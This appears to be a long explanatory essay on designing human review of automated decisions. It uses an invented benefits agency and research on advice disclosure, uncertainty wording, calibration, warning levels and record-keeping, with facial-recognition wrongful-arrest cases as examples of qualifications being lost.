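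The researchers chose which scores to withhold by checking them against the patients' known diagnoses. They withheld every wrong score and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of the withheld scores. This let them study how clinicians respond to a withheld score without also testing a method for finding the wrong ones. In real use, the diagnosis isn't available to check against, so a system would withhold more correct scores and show some wrong ones. Withholding would probably help less than it did here.

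The study is also evidence against a common assumption in research on deferral, that people decide a passed case as they would without any software. At the benefits agency, a record might mark residence and household size as "confirmed" and leave the income line blank. An officer could take the blank to mean that the system found no problem with income. To avoid this, the record for the two-income claim opens with the income question and states both possible outcomes, but nobody has tested whether that prevents the mistake.

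### When is the tentative answer worth showing?

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, turn the choice into a rule:

value of information = reviewer's expected loss without the advice − reviewer's expected loss with it

The system should show its advice only when this value is positive. The formula uses the decisions that people actually make, so the value is negative if the advice misleads them more than it helps. Under the earlier test for including a detail in the record, extra information could never do harm, because that test assumed the reviewer would make the best decision with the information available.

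Suppose that reviewers at the invented agency err on 20% of borderline medical claims when they work alone and on 15% when they see the tentative answer. If an error costs 500, showing the answer saves an average of 25 per claim. Suppose also that on claims with conflicting documents, they err on 8% alone and 12% when they see the answer. Showing it then adds an average cost of 20 per claim, so the system should hide it for these claims.

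If advice takes substantial resources to obtain, the agency can limit the share of cases that receive it. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy is then to give advice on the cases where it is most valuable, stopping when the agency reaches the limit or the value of further advice falls to zero.

Nobody can judge the same case for the first time both with and without advice, so the value has to come from different people. An agency could give each claim in a sample to two reviewers, show the tentative answer to only one, and train a model to predict the error rate of each group. Giacchetta and colleagues estimate each error rate separately for each possible correct answer:

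expected error = sum over possible answers of P(answer is correct) × P(reviewer is wrong if it is correct)

The system's advice can have opposite effects on different types of case. For example, it might help officers recognise ineligible claimants but make them suspicious of eligible ones.

Showing people the system's advice had opposite effects in two existing collections of human judgements. When people decided whether emails were fraudulent, seeing the software's answer for every email reduced their accuracy from about 79% to 76%. When people sorted blurred or otherwise noisy photographs into 16 categories, seeing advice for every photograph raised their accuracy from about 77% to 85%. The advice was a single answer for emails but a set of possible answers for photographs, so the comparison doesn't show whether the type of task or the form of the advice made the difference.

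Selective disclosure did slightly better than always or never showing advice. On emails, accuracy reached about 81% when the system could show advice on at most 30% of them. On photographs, it reached about 86% with a limit of 90%. But the learned policy depends on accurate estimates of when advice will help. With higher limits on emails, it showed advice that it wrongly predicted would help, and accuracy fell slightly below the level without advice.

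Showing advice on the cases where the software was least certain worked badly on emails and never worked better than showing none. Giacchetta and colleagues explain that uncertainty measures how difficult a case is, not how much advice would help. An agency's system may be rightly unsure about the two-income claim and still have nothing useful to suggest, so the agency may need one rule for passing claims to reviewers and another for showing them tentative answers.

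Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with 545 people, each of whom judged 20 emails or photographs. The learned policy decided when to show advice to some participants, while others requested it themselves. Participants could see advice on at most 6 or 14 of the 20 items. People judging photographs were right 80% of the time when the policy chose and 77% when they chose themselves. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, a difference that could be due to chance.

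People were less willing to follow advice on emails if they had not asked for it. Their answers matched the advice 85% of the time when the policy provided it and 96% when they had requested it. On photographs the rates were 91% and 93%, but any answer within the suggested set counted as a match. If the software's answer had replaced the participant's whenever the policy showed advice on an email, accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%. People therefore relied on this advice too little, which is the opposite of automation bias.

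One possible reason, which the paper draws from psychology, is that people value outcomes they produce themselves more than those that come from elsewhere. A simpler one is that people who ask for advice on an email probably have no firm opinion about it, while unrequested advice also reaches people who have already made up their minds. The studies tested neither explanation. Reviewers might make more use of the tentative answer if they could request it, but they would have to recognise when they need it.

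An agency is justified in showing a tentative answer immediately only if it has measured a benefit from doing so for that type of case, or if the system passed the case on without being in doubt. For example, if a claim plainly qualifies for a backdated payment that only an officer may approve, the officer is reviewing a proposal and needs to see it. The officer can still approve it too readily, so the record should include the evidence for the proposal.

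### Showing a set of possible answers

The system can show the reviewer a conformal prediction set instead of one tentative answer. This is a set of possible answers built to include the correct one in a chosen share of cases. It can help when a claim has many possible determinations, but not when it has only two. Suppose the agency sorts self-employed claimants into 12 trades, each with its own rules for expenses. The system might narrow a deckhand's work down to "fishing" or "shipping", so the reviewer would only have to compare the rules for two trades instead of 12.

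*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such sets in a randomised trial. Participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They had 20 possible answers for the photographs and 10 for each of the other tasks. One group received no help, one saw the model's three most likely answers, and one saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that both included the correct answer about equally often.

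In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists of three answers. The conformal sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers and were larger when the model was less certain. Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people used the size of a set as a sign of the model's uncertainty. The sets' shorter average length may also have helped. People were not always faster with conformal sets than with no help.

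This trial does not show that a set is better than a single tentative answer, because no group saw a single answer. An earlier study compared the two, but Cresswell and colleagues object that its researchers picked images to highlight cases where the single answer was wrong. This trial also included easy items that a system would normally decide itself, so its findings may not hold for cases passed to reviewers, where the sets are longer and the model performs worse.

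*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that a set of answers may show more clearly than a single answer that several possibilities fit the evidence. But it argues that there is no well-defined best way for a person to use such a set. The set "fishing or shipping" does not show whether the two are equally likely or one is nine times as likely as the other, and the reviewer needs to know this to weigh the consequences of an error. A set is therefore justified when the system can rule out most of the possible answers and the reviewer has evidence for choosing among the rest. The reviewer also needs to know that the correct answer may be missing from the set.

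### Revealing the answer after the reviewer has decided

The system can also hide its tentative answer until the reviewer has recorded one. This ensures that the reviewer forms a view from the evidence first, but it does not remove the influence of the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of experts in computational pathology, participants gave an assessment, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. The study measured how far they moved:

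weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (AI's − first)

A value of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its estimate. The average was 0.51, so an expert who first estimated 20 and then saw an AI estimate of 40 would end up at about 30. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure, so this safeguard may be weakest when the agency's queue is longest.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a similar sequence with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Participants judged X-rays of arms and hands, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, nor among students when the X-ray showed an injury or disease.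 Everyone made a judgement before seeing any feedback, so the study does not show whether this was better than seeing the AI's diagnosis immediately.

Whether a reviewer should change their answer to match the system's depends on how reliable the system is on the cases it passes to reviewers. Suppose that reviewers get 85% of these cases right on their own, that the system's tentative answer is right in 60%, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases with two possible answers, the reviewer and the system would agree on 57 and disagree on 43. When they disagreed, the reviewer would be right 34 times and the system 9 times. A reviewer who always switched to the system's answer would correct 9 errors and make 34 new ones.

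The disagreements are still useful because those 43 claims contain 9 of the reviewer's 15 errors. The agency could ask the reviewer to check the evidence again, or send the claim to a second reviewer without showing either answer. It would probably catch fewer errors than this calculation suggests, since Bondi and colleagues found that people and software often fail on the same cases. Changing an answer merely because the system disagrees would make sense only if the system were right more often than the reviewer. Under the cost rule, a system with that record would usually have decided the claim itself.

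Delayed disclosure is therefore worth the extra time when errors have serious consequences, reviewers are not rushed, and the system uses evidence or patterns that they may have missed. It would achieve little for the two-income claim, because the system has only the same two documents as the reviewer. If the agency delays the answer, it should keep the reviewer's first determination as well as the final one. It can then count how often the advice corrected an error and how often it caused one. Reviewers who know that a suggestion is coming may put less care into their first answer, so the agency should also have reviewers decide some claims without any suggestion.

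## How should uncertainty be expressed to the reviewer?

Whether or not the record shows a tentative answer, it has to express the system's doubt in some form. For the invented claim with two incomes, there are at least six options:

| Form | Example | What it conveys | How a reviewer may misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "50% likely to be eligible" | A number to weigh against the costs of an error | As a measurement, when the system simply had no reason to prefer either document |
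| Frequency | "Of 100 claims like this one, 50 were eligible" | The same number and the group of cases behind it | As a count of 100 investigated claims with the same problem, which the agency may not have |
| Range | "30% to 70% likely to be eligible" | How imprecise the estimate is | As firm limits, although the true figure could lie outside them |
| Verbal term | "Roughly even chance of being eligible" | A rough level of probability | As a different level from the one intended |
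| Graded flag | Amber | The claim's place in a ranking | As a sign of urgency or suspicion, when it stands for doubt |
| Plain statement | "The payslip shows 1,480 and the employer's return 1,840. Nobody has asked the employer." | The cause of the doubt and the next step | As a sign that both documents are equally reliable |

The plain statement is the most useful for this claim because it prompts the reviewer to make a telephone call. The 50% figure is only another way of saying that the system cannot tell which document is right. A number helps more when no further evidence is available and the reviewer still has to decide. With the invented costs used earlier, paying a claim is cheaper than refusing it whenever the chance of eligibility is above 23%, so a reviewer with a borderline medical claim needs to know whether that chance is 15% or 40%.

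### Likelihood and the quality of the evidence

"Fairly confident that the applicant is eligible" could mean that eligibility is fairly likely, or that the evidence for the estimate is fairly good. Suppose a system estimates that two applicants for a sickness allowance each have a 70% chance of being eligible. The first has a complete medical file, and 70% of 2,000 past applicants with similar files were eligible. The second has sent only a two-year-old letter from a doctor. Another document would probably change the first estimate very little, but it could move the second to 10% or 95%. The reviewer should decide the first case now and ask the second applicant for a recent medical report. If the record shows only "70%", the reviewer can't tell the two cases apart.

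US intelligence analysts have to keep likelihood and confidence apart under a directive known as ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. In the directive, likelihood refers to an event, while confidence refers to the basis for a judgement, such as the amount and quality of the source material. Analysts who state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", may not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. For likelihood, they must use one of two sets of terms:

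| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, a flawed analysis that preceded the 2003 war, used terms for confidence without explaining them. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require checks on whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly.

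A benefits system that followed ICD 203 might write of the second applicant: "The applicant is likely (55–80%) to be eligible. Confidence in this estimate is low because the only medical evidence is two years old." The directive also tells analysts to state what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would change it. For this applicant, that would be a recent report from their doctor.

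### How readers interpret words such as "likely"

Organisations define the same probability words differently. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, compared the American scale with the one British Defence Intelligence used at the time and found that the two scales defined every phrase differently. "Unlikely" meant 20–45% on the American scale and 15–20% on the British one.

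Readers differ even more, including when they can consult a definition. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people at an American university to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also open a table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each term.

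A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those whose text gave no numbers, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Adding the numerical range to the sentence lowered these medians to 24% and 17%, and reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%.

At the invented agency, such a misreading could reverse a decision. Suppose the system writes "very unlikely to be eligible" for a claim that has a 10% chance of being eligible. Refusing the claim would cost 100 on average, and paying it would cost 270. A reviewer who took the phrase to mean 33% would calculate average costs of 330 for refusing and 201 for paying, and would pay the claim.

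Budescu, Por and colleagues extended the test to 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC's authors intended. Putting numbers beside the words again helped, and it made people's readings of the terms more similar across languages.

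Wintle, Fraser and colleagues ran a similar test of the ICD 203 terms in *Verbal probabilities* (2019). They showed sentences from US intelligence reports to 924 members of the public and asked for the lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability intended. The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, as a share of the span the two ranges cover together. For example, if a participant answers 1–15% for "very unlikely", which is officially 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points of a 19-point span, or about 53%.

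| How participants could see the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| By holding the mouse over the term | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

The link and the mouse-over text had little effect, partly because fewer than half of the participants used them. An agency that prints "likely" in its records and explains the term in a manual should expect a similar result.

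Estimates also varied more for the negative terms "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for "likely" and "very likely", so "likely to be ineligible" may be safer than "unlikely to be eligible".

An agency could also define its probability terms by how people already use them. Ho and colleagues built scales from American participants' estimates and tested them on British and Australian participants. Between 41% and 50% of estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with about 26% for the IPCC's. Some of the gain comes from wider ranges, since "very likely" covers 75–100% on one of the new scales instead of 90–100%. A scale like that is easier to understand, but it no longer has a separate term for a probability as high as 97%.

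Some professionals object to numbers. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief calls the ICD 203 scale cumbersome and claims that analysts seldom use it. That matters less for software, which can print the range every time. Members of a Canadian intelligence unit that Wintle and colleagues describe worried that percentages would look like scientific measurements, although they later got used to them. The record can address this worry by giving the source of the number, such as "from 400 past claims" or "an assumption that both documents are equally reliable".

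Even a term that everyone understands correctly may be too coarse. "Unlikely" covers 20–45%, a range that includes the 23% point at which paying becomes cheaper than refusing. If the system has a reliable figure, such as 21% or 40%, the reviewer needs it as well as the word.

### Scores on the cases the system passes on

A score can be calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and still mislead a reviewer who sees only some of the cases. Suppose the system gives its tentative answer a 90% chance of being right on each of 1,000 claims, and is right on 900. It decides most of them but passes on the 100 whose documents conflict, regardless of their score (the figures are invented):

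| Claims with a score of 90% | Number | Tentative answer right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by the system | 900 | 840 | 93% |
| Passed to a reviewer | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The reviewer sees only the 100 passed claims, and among these claims a displayed "90%" corresponds to an actual rate of 60%. The score is correct for the whole group, but the system selects which claims to pass using a feature that the score does not account for.

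The problem would not arise if the system chose cases by score alone and its scores were calibrated at every level. Language models do not seem to be calibrated this way. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If an agency averaged such a model's scores over all its claims, the two errors would partly cancel out, but the reviewers, who receive mostly hard claims, would still see the overconfident scores.

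The agency can correct this by recalculating the score from past cases passed to reviewers, separately for each reason for passing. In the example, the record would then show 60% for claims with conflicting documents. To do this, the agency must know the correct outcome of enough such claims. Until it does, it should leave the score out and state that the documents conflict.

### A certainty display for radiologists

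In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) tested a percentage of this kind on doctors. Four radiologists judged 200 suspicious breast lesions, 99 of which had been shown by biopsy to be malignant. They first judged the images alone, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the software, and then saw its prediction with a certainty between 0 and 100%. They could change their answer at each stage.

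The radiologists were right on 75.0% of the lesions without help, 75.3% with the heatmap and 77.8% with all of the software's output. The software was right on about 73%, so it helped people who were slightly more accurate than it was. All four radiologists said the software's stated certainty affected their trust in a prediction, and they reported changing their minds when it reached 70–80% and the heatmap looked plausible.

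These results do not show how much the certainty display contributed. The researchers tested it only in combination with the heatmap, and the final accuracy figure reflects the prediction and the certainty together. The stages also always came in the same order, so radiologists may have waited for the later information before changing an answer that the heatmap had already made them doubt. A clearer test would show the prediction to every radiologist and add the certainty for a randomly chosen half.

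Jungmann and colleagues also acknowledge that the software's certainty was not calibrated. The radiologists changed diagnoses when the software reported "70–80%" certainty, although nobody had established how often it was right at that level.

### What readers infer from a language model's explanation

A language model's users often see no confidence score, so they have to judge its confidence from its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. In the main experiments, 301 people read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all since overtaken by newer models, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their words.

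The participants generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers and were poor at telling right ones from wrong ones. For a pair of one right and one wrong answer, their estimates were higher for the right one only about 59–60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time, so it contained usable information about errors that the models' explanations did not convey.

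Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. In one set of questions, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, while the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Similarly, a fluent paragraph in a hand-over record about why the payslip looks genuine could make a reviewer trust the payslip more, even if it added no evidence beyond the payslip itself.

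Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants responded to these phrases as intended. When the researchers kept only the responses where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, participants estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sadi and colleagues found that models seldom hedge their wrong answers unprompted, so the phrase should be based on a measured confidence score.

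Matching the phrase to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but it did not make the answers they chose themselves on the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to correct an answer they doubted. A benefits reviewer is in a better position if the record lists a source that could settle the doubt, such as the employer's payroll office.

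### Graded warnings and yes/no warnings

A graded flag sorts cases into a few levels, such as yellow and red, instead of marking each one as a problem or not. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared the two in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014). They asked 44 students to run a simulated chemical plant, where they calculated orders while a warning system checked 100 containers. The students had to decide whether to repair each container that the system flagged, without any other information about it. All three systems flagged 68 containers:

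| System | Flag | Containers flagged | Chance of a real fault | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two warning levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three warning levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two warning levels than with the yes/no system, and fewest with three. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, while the number of missed faults did not fall significantly. With two levels, students ignored 40 yellow warnings. At a fault rate of 29%, about 12 of those containers would have been faulty.

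The improvement may have come from a stricter threshold rather than from the extra levels. Students with three levels repaired most red and amber containers and almost no yellow ones, so they may have treated the scale as a yes/no warning. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested this by adding a yes/no system that warned less often. Like the system with three warning levels, it helped people separate real faults from false alarms, and it led to the fewest missed faults of all the systems. This is surprising, since a stricter system misses more faults itself. People presumably made up for this by taking its warnings more seriously.

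Other studies disagree about graded warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a 2026 paper, cites a simulator study in which drivers trusted graded alerts more and responded less often to unnecessary ones. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found no benefit from using three alert levels instead of two.

In these experiments, people made quick decisions during another task, whereas a benefits reviewer can open the file. The results still suggest that busy reviewers would leave the lowest level of a graded queue unread. Before adding a yellow flag for mildly doubtful claims, an agency should ask whether it would accept those claims going unread. If it would, the system could decide them itself. If not, reviewers need a reason to open them, such as the name of the missing document.

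### Qualifications attached to every case

A qualification is a statement that limits what a reader may conclude from a determination. If the same qualification appears on every case, it doesn't help the reviewer judge any particular one. Suppose the system's tentative answer is wrong on 30 of 100 claims passed to reviewers, and every record carries the line "This result may be inaccurate". A reviewer who reads the line has no reason to change the estimate that each answer has a 30% chance of being wrong.

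Now suppose that the system attaches "The income sources disagree" to only 40 of the 100 claims, and that its answer is wrong on 24 of those. The chance of an error is 60% for a claim with this qualification and 10% (6 out of 60) for one without it. In general, a qualification changes the odds of an error as follows:

odds after reading it = odds before × (share of wrong answers that carry it ÷ share of right answers that carry it)

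For the universal line, both shares are 100%, so the odds stay the same. For the specific line, the shares are 80% (24 of 30) and about 23% (16 of 70), which multiplies the odds by 3.5.

Putting a warning on every record can also do harm, because reviewers who learn to skip the first line may skip it even when it contains something new. Designers may still prefer such warnings because nobody can blame them for leaving one out.

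An agency can test a qualification by asking whether it varies with the case and whether it tells the reviewer what to do differently:

| Qualification | Varies with the case? | Says what to do differently? |
|---|---|---|
| "Automated results may contain errors." | No | No |
| "Check the claimant's identity before paying." (on every claim) | No | Yes |
| "Confidence: 50%." | Yes | No |
| "The payslip and the employer's return disagree. Ask the payroll office which is right." | Yes | Yes |

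The first can be left out. The second is a sensible instruction, but it applies to every claim, so it belongs in the reviewers' procedures. The third needs a stated reason before a reviewer can act on it. The fourth belongs in the record as it stands.

Budescu and colleagues similarly advise the IPCC to name the source of each important uncertainty, such as insufficient data or unreliable measurements, and to indicate how far further research could reduce it. ODNI also warns analysts against boilerplate when they explain whether a judgement has changed since an earlier report, and asks them to show what new information or reasoning led to the judgement.

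When a serious problem temporarily affects every claim, such as the system using last year's income limit since Monday, the agency should send all its reviewers one notice and correct the software instead of adding a line to each record. A qualification can also pass the test by showing that the reviewer can stop looking for evidence. For the applicant with the complete medical file, "No further medical evidence is available" means the reviewer should decide now, because waiting would not improve the decision.

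## How can the limits of a determination be recorded so that later readers see them?

A qualification protects people only while it stays attached to the determination. After a reviewer closes a file, a payment system, a clerk writing to the claimant, an appeal panel and the officer who handles next year's claim may all use the result. Most of them receive a copy or summary of the result, not the record the reviewer worked from.

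### How a qualification disappears

In the invented claim with two incomes, suppose that nobody can reach the employer and the reviewer writes:

> Income not established. The payslip (1,480) and the employer's return (1,840) disagree, and the employer has not replied.

The agency's payment database has a field called "income verified", which accepts only "yes" or "no". "Yes" would be false, so a clerk enters "no". That night a program copies the field, without the reviewer's note, to the software that writes letters. The claimant receives a refusal that reads "you failed to prove your income".

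The yes/no field caused the first problem, because "no" can mean that nobody checked the income, that the evidence conflicts, or that the claimant gave a false figure. Suppose that of 100 claims marked "no", 60 lack a document, 35 contain conflicting documents and 5 contain a false figure. An officer who reads "no" as a sign of dishonesty would be wrong about 95 of them.

The nightly copy then removed the explanation. Software usually transfers data field by field, and a free-text note is lost if the receiving system has no field for it, so whoever writes the note can't assume that later readers will see it.

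Finally, the letter template turned a code into a sentence. Its writer had to choose a single sentence to cover every claim marked "no", and chose one that blames the claimant. But this claimant sent the document the agency asked for, and the conflict arose from the employer's return. The letter also doesn't mention that a bank statement might settle the matter.

Nobody in this chain knowingly wrote anything false. Checking each step against the one before might not reveal the problem, so the agency should compare a sample of letters with the reviewers' original notes. The error can also return to the system if the agency trains its next model on past refusals. The model may learn to treat claimants with conflicting documents as ineligible, although nobody established that they are.

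### Police leads that became identifications

Facial recognition provides examples, and lawsuits have made some of the documents public. The software compares a suspect's picture with a database of photographs and lists the most similar faces. If the suspect isn't in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else. Police policies therefore often describe a result as a lead to investigate, not an identification. According to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*, an Ohio court in a murder case cited a similar warning that Clearview AI gives customers of its facial recognition software.

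In 2019, Detroit police used a facial-recognition result to seek a warrant for Robert Williams, whom they wrongly suspected of stealing watches. Williams later sued, with legal representation that included the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation. According to his *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the lead report stated in capitals that it was not a positive identification, but the detective's warrant request said that facial recognition "came back with a hit" for Williams.

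The request allegedly omitted other limits too. The suspect's face was blurred, dark and partly hidden, and the software had matched it to Williams's expired driving licence, not his current one. The woman who picked him out of six photographs had seen the theft only in the same poor video. A magistrate approved the warrant, and Williams spent about 30 hours in jail. The city settled the case in 2024 without admitting liability.

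In another case, a bank investigator's wording changed between two memos written ten days apart. Letters that the ACLU (2026) sent to police in Maryland quote both. The first memo told one county's police that an alert had "suggested, using facial recognition software," that Kimberlee Williams was the suspect in a fraud, although it also called a comparison of photographs an "identification". The second told two other police forces that the impostor "was recognized as" Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. It mentioned neither the software nor the alert, and the first county's suspicion now looked like supporting evidence. Williams spent six months in jail, although she lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, according to Yu and Wessler in *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*.

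The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) investigated how widely police treat leads as identifications. Of the 75 departments it found using facial recognition, 40 shared records of cases that had led to arrests. For 17 of the 40, the records were not detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. In one report, police called an unconfirmed result a "100% match".

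These figures count departments, so they do not show how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest. The Post knew of at least eight wrongful arrests in January 2025, and Yu and Wessler listed 14 in April 2026. The true number may be higher, because police seldom disclose that they used the software. Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds* excerpts an earlier Post investigation, which found officers writing that they had identified suspects "through investigative means", so readers would not know there was a match to question.

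Better records would not have prevented every one of these arrests. In St. Louis, a detective built a case against Christopher Gatlin from a facial-recognition result, although the city's policy called such results "nonscientific" and warned officers not to rely on them alone. A man whom Reno police wrongly arrested has also sued. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes his complaint, which states that the arresting officer admitted under oath that the match needed corroboration and had none. Even if the first reader ignores a warning in the record, the prosecutor, the magistrate and the defence lawyer can still see it.

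Later readers depend more on the record because they may have nothing else. In 2023, a Detroit search produced 73 candidates for a woman involved in a carjacking, and an analyst narrowed them to one lead, Porcha Woodruff. The victim picked her from a photo line-up, and police arrested her. She was eight months pregnant, and the officer in charge realised on seeing her that she was the wrong woman.

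Woodruff sued and lost. In the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained that a court reviewing whether a warrant had enough support can look only at "the four corners of the affidavit", the officer's written statement. That statement did not mention that Woodruff's line-up photograph was eight years old, or that she had a tattoo that the officer had not seen on the suspect. Under the rules the judge applied, an omission counts only if it was important to the case for an arrest and the officer made it deliberately or recklessly, and she found that neither omission met this test. The judge did not decide whether the software had tainted the identification, because Woodruff had not made that argument.

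### A record that keeps its limits

A qualification has to be part of the result, or it can be lost when the result is copied. The agency can do this by giving each question one of three states. "Determined" means the evidence supports an answer well enough to act on it. "Provisional" means the agency is acting on an answer for now and has named an event that will make it review that answer. "Not determined" means the agency has no answer.

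The lasting record for the invented claim might then look like this:

| Field | Entry for claim 2207 |
|---|---|
| Was June income below 1,600? | Not determined |
| Is the claimant eligible for June? | Provisional: eligible |
| Questions not answered | Which document is wrong, if either; whether the return includes pay for May. Nobody has investigated dishonesty. |
| Inputs and dates | Payslip of 30 June; employer's return filed on 5 July |
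| System | Version 4.2; pays above 82% and refuses below 5.5% |
| Reason for passing | Conflicting sources: 1,480 and 1,840 |
| Reviewer's decision | Pay for June (24 July) |
| Reviewer's reasons | The payroll office did not answer two calls. A wrongful refusal would do more harm than a wrongful payment. |
| Remaining doubt | The evidence favours neither income figure. |
| Reopen if | The employer confirms or corrects the return, or a bank statement arrives. The team leader checks on 1 August. |

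The first two rows separate what the agency knows from what it decides. It has to pay or refuse without knowing the June income. An officer who later sees the payment should not treat it as proof that the income was below the limit, just as a refusal would not have proved the opposite.

Listing the *questions not answered* stops readers from using a result to settle those questions. Police in Miami arrested Jason Vernau after running an image from a bank's camera through facial recognition. The Post reports that the software identified him correctly, but that he had only been cashing a legitimate cheque and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. The police treated a match that showed only who was in the image as showing who had committed the fraud.

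*Dates* matter because an input can go out of date without looking wrong, as with Woodruff's old photograph. The *version and thresholds* let the agency find other affected claims if it later discovers that version 4.2 misread employers' returns. They also explain why the system decided one claim itself but sent a similar one to a reviewer a month later, after somebody changed a threshold.

*The event that reopens the case* needs a date and a person responsible for checking it. In Woodruff's case, the officer told a magistrate about the mistake on the day of the arrest and a prosecutor the next morning. The officer said the prosecutor promised to "update the case". Ten days later, at a hearing, a different prosecutor had no information about dropping the case, and the charges stood until 7 March, 19 days after the arrest. A correction has to reach everyone who received the original result,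 so the agency should keep a list of each determination's recipients.

Receiving systems also have to accept all three states. If the payment database still has only "yes" and "no", the transfer should fail and alert somebody instead of converting "not determined" into "no". The template for the claimant's letter should include the reason the case was passed to a reviewer, such as "Your payslip and your employer's return show different incomes".

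Detroit's police adopted some of these measures when they settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. Their new policy, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), requires officers to include the lead report with any warrant request for a person named in the report. The report or an accompanying form must show the suspect's picture before and after any editing, and list anything that makes the match less reliable, such as poor light or a partly covered face. It must also date the matching photograph and any other photographs of the same person in the database.

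Like Williams's lead report, the report still carries a fixed warning that a lead is not a positive identification, but the new details let a magistrate judge the particular match. The court can enforce the settlement for four years, but the order does not show how well officers have followed the policy.

### Why agreement needs reasons too

If reviewers have to explain themselves only when they overrule the system, agreeing is quicker. A later reader cannot tell whether a reviewer examined the evidence and agreed, or clicked "accept" without opening the file. The agency also learns of the system's errors only when reviewers notice them.

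Requiring signatures does not ensure that later readers see the limits of a determination. A second analyst reviewed the lead that named Woodruff, and a manager confirmed it. In Robert Williams's case, the complaint alleges that the sergeant who approved the warrant request had an administrative job in timekeeping and no experience with investigations.

Even a detailed reason may add nothing to the software's match. According to the Post, the examiner who picked Williams out of hundreds of possible matches later testified that she "loved" the thickness of his lips and the growth pattern of his facial hair. These details only describe the resemblance that led the software to select him.

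A photo line-up can have the same weakness, because the software has already found somebody who looks like the suspect. Suppose a lead has a 20% chance of being right and a witness picks the guilty person 80% of the time (these figures are also invented). If the witness would pick a randomly chosen innocent person only 10% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt from 20% to 67%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, the chance of guilt rises only to 25%. Yu and Wessler link at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups that directly followed a facial-recognition result.

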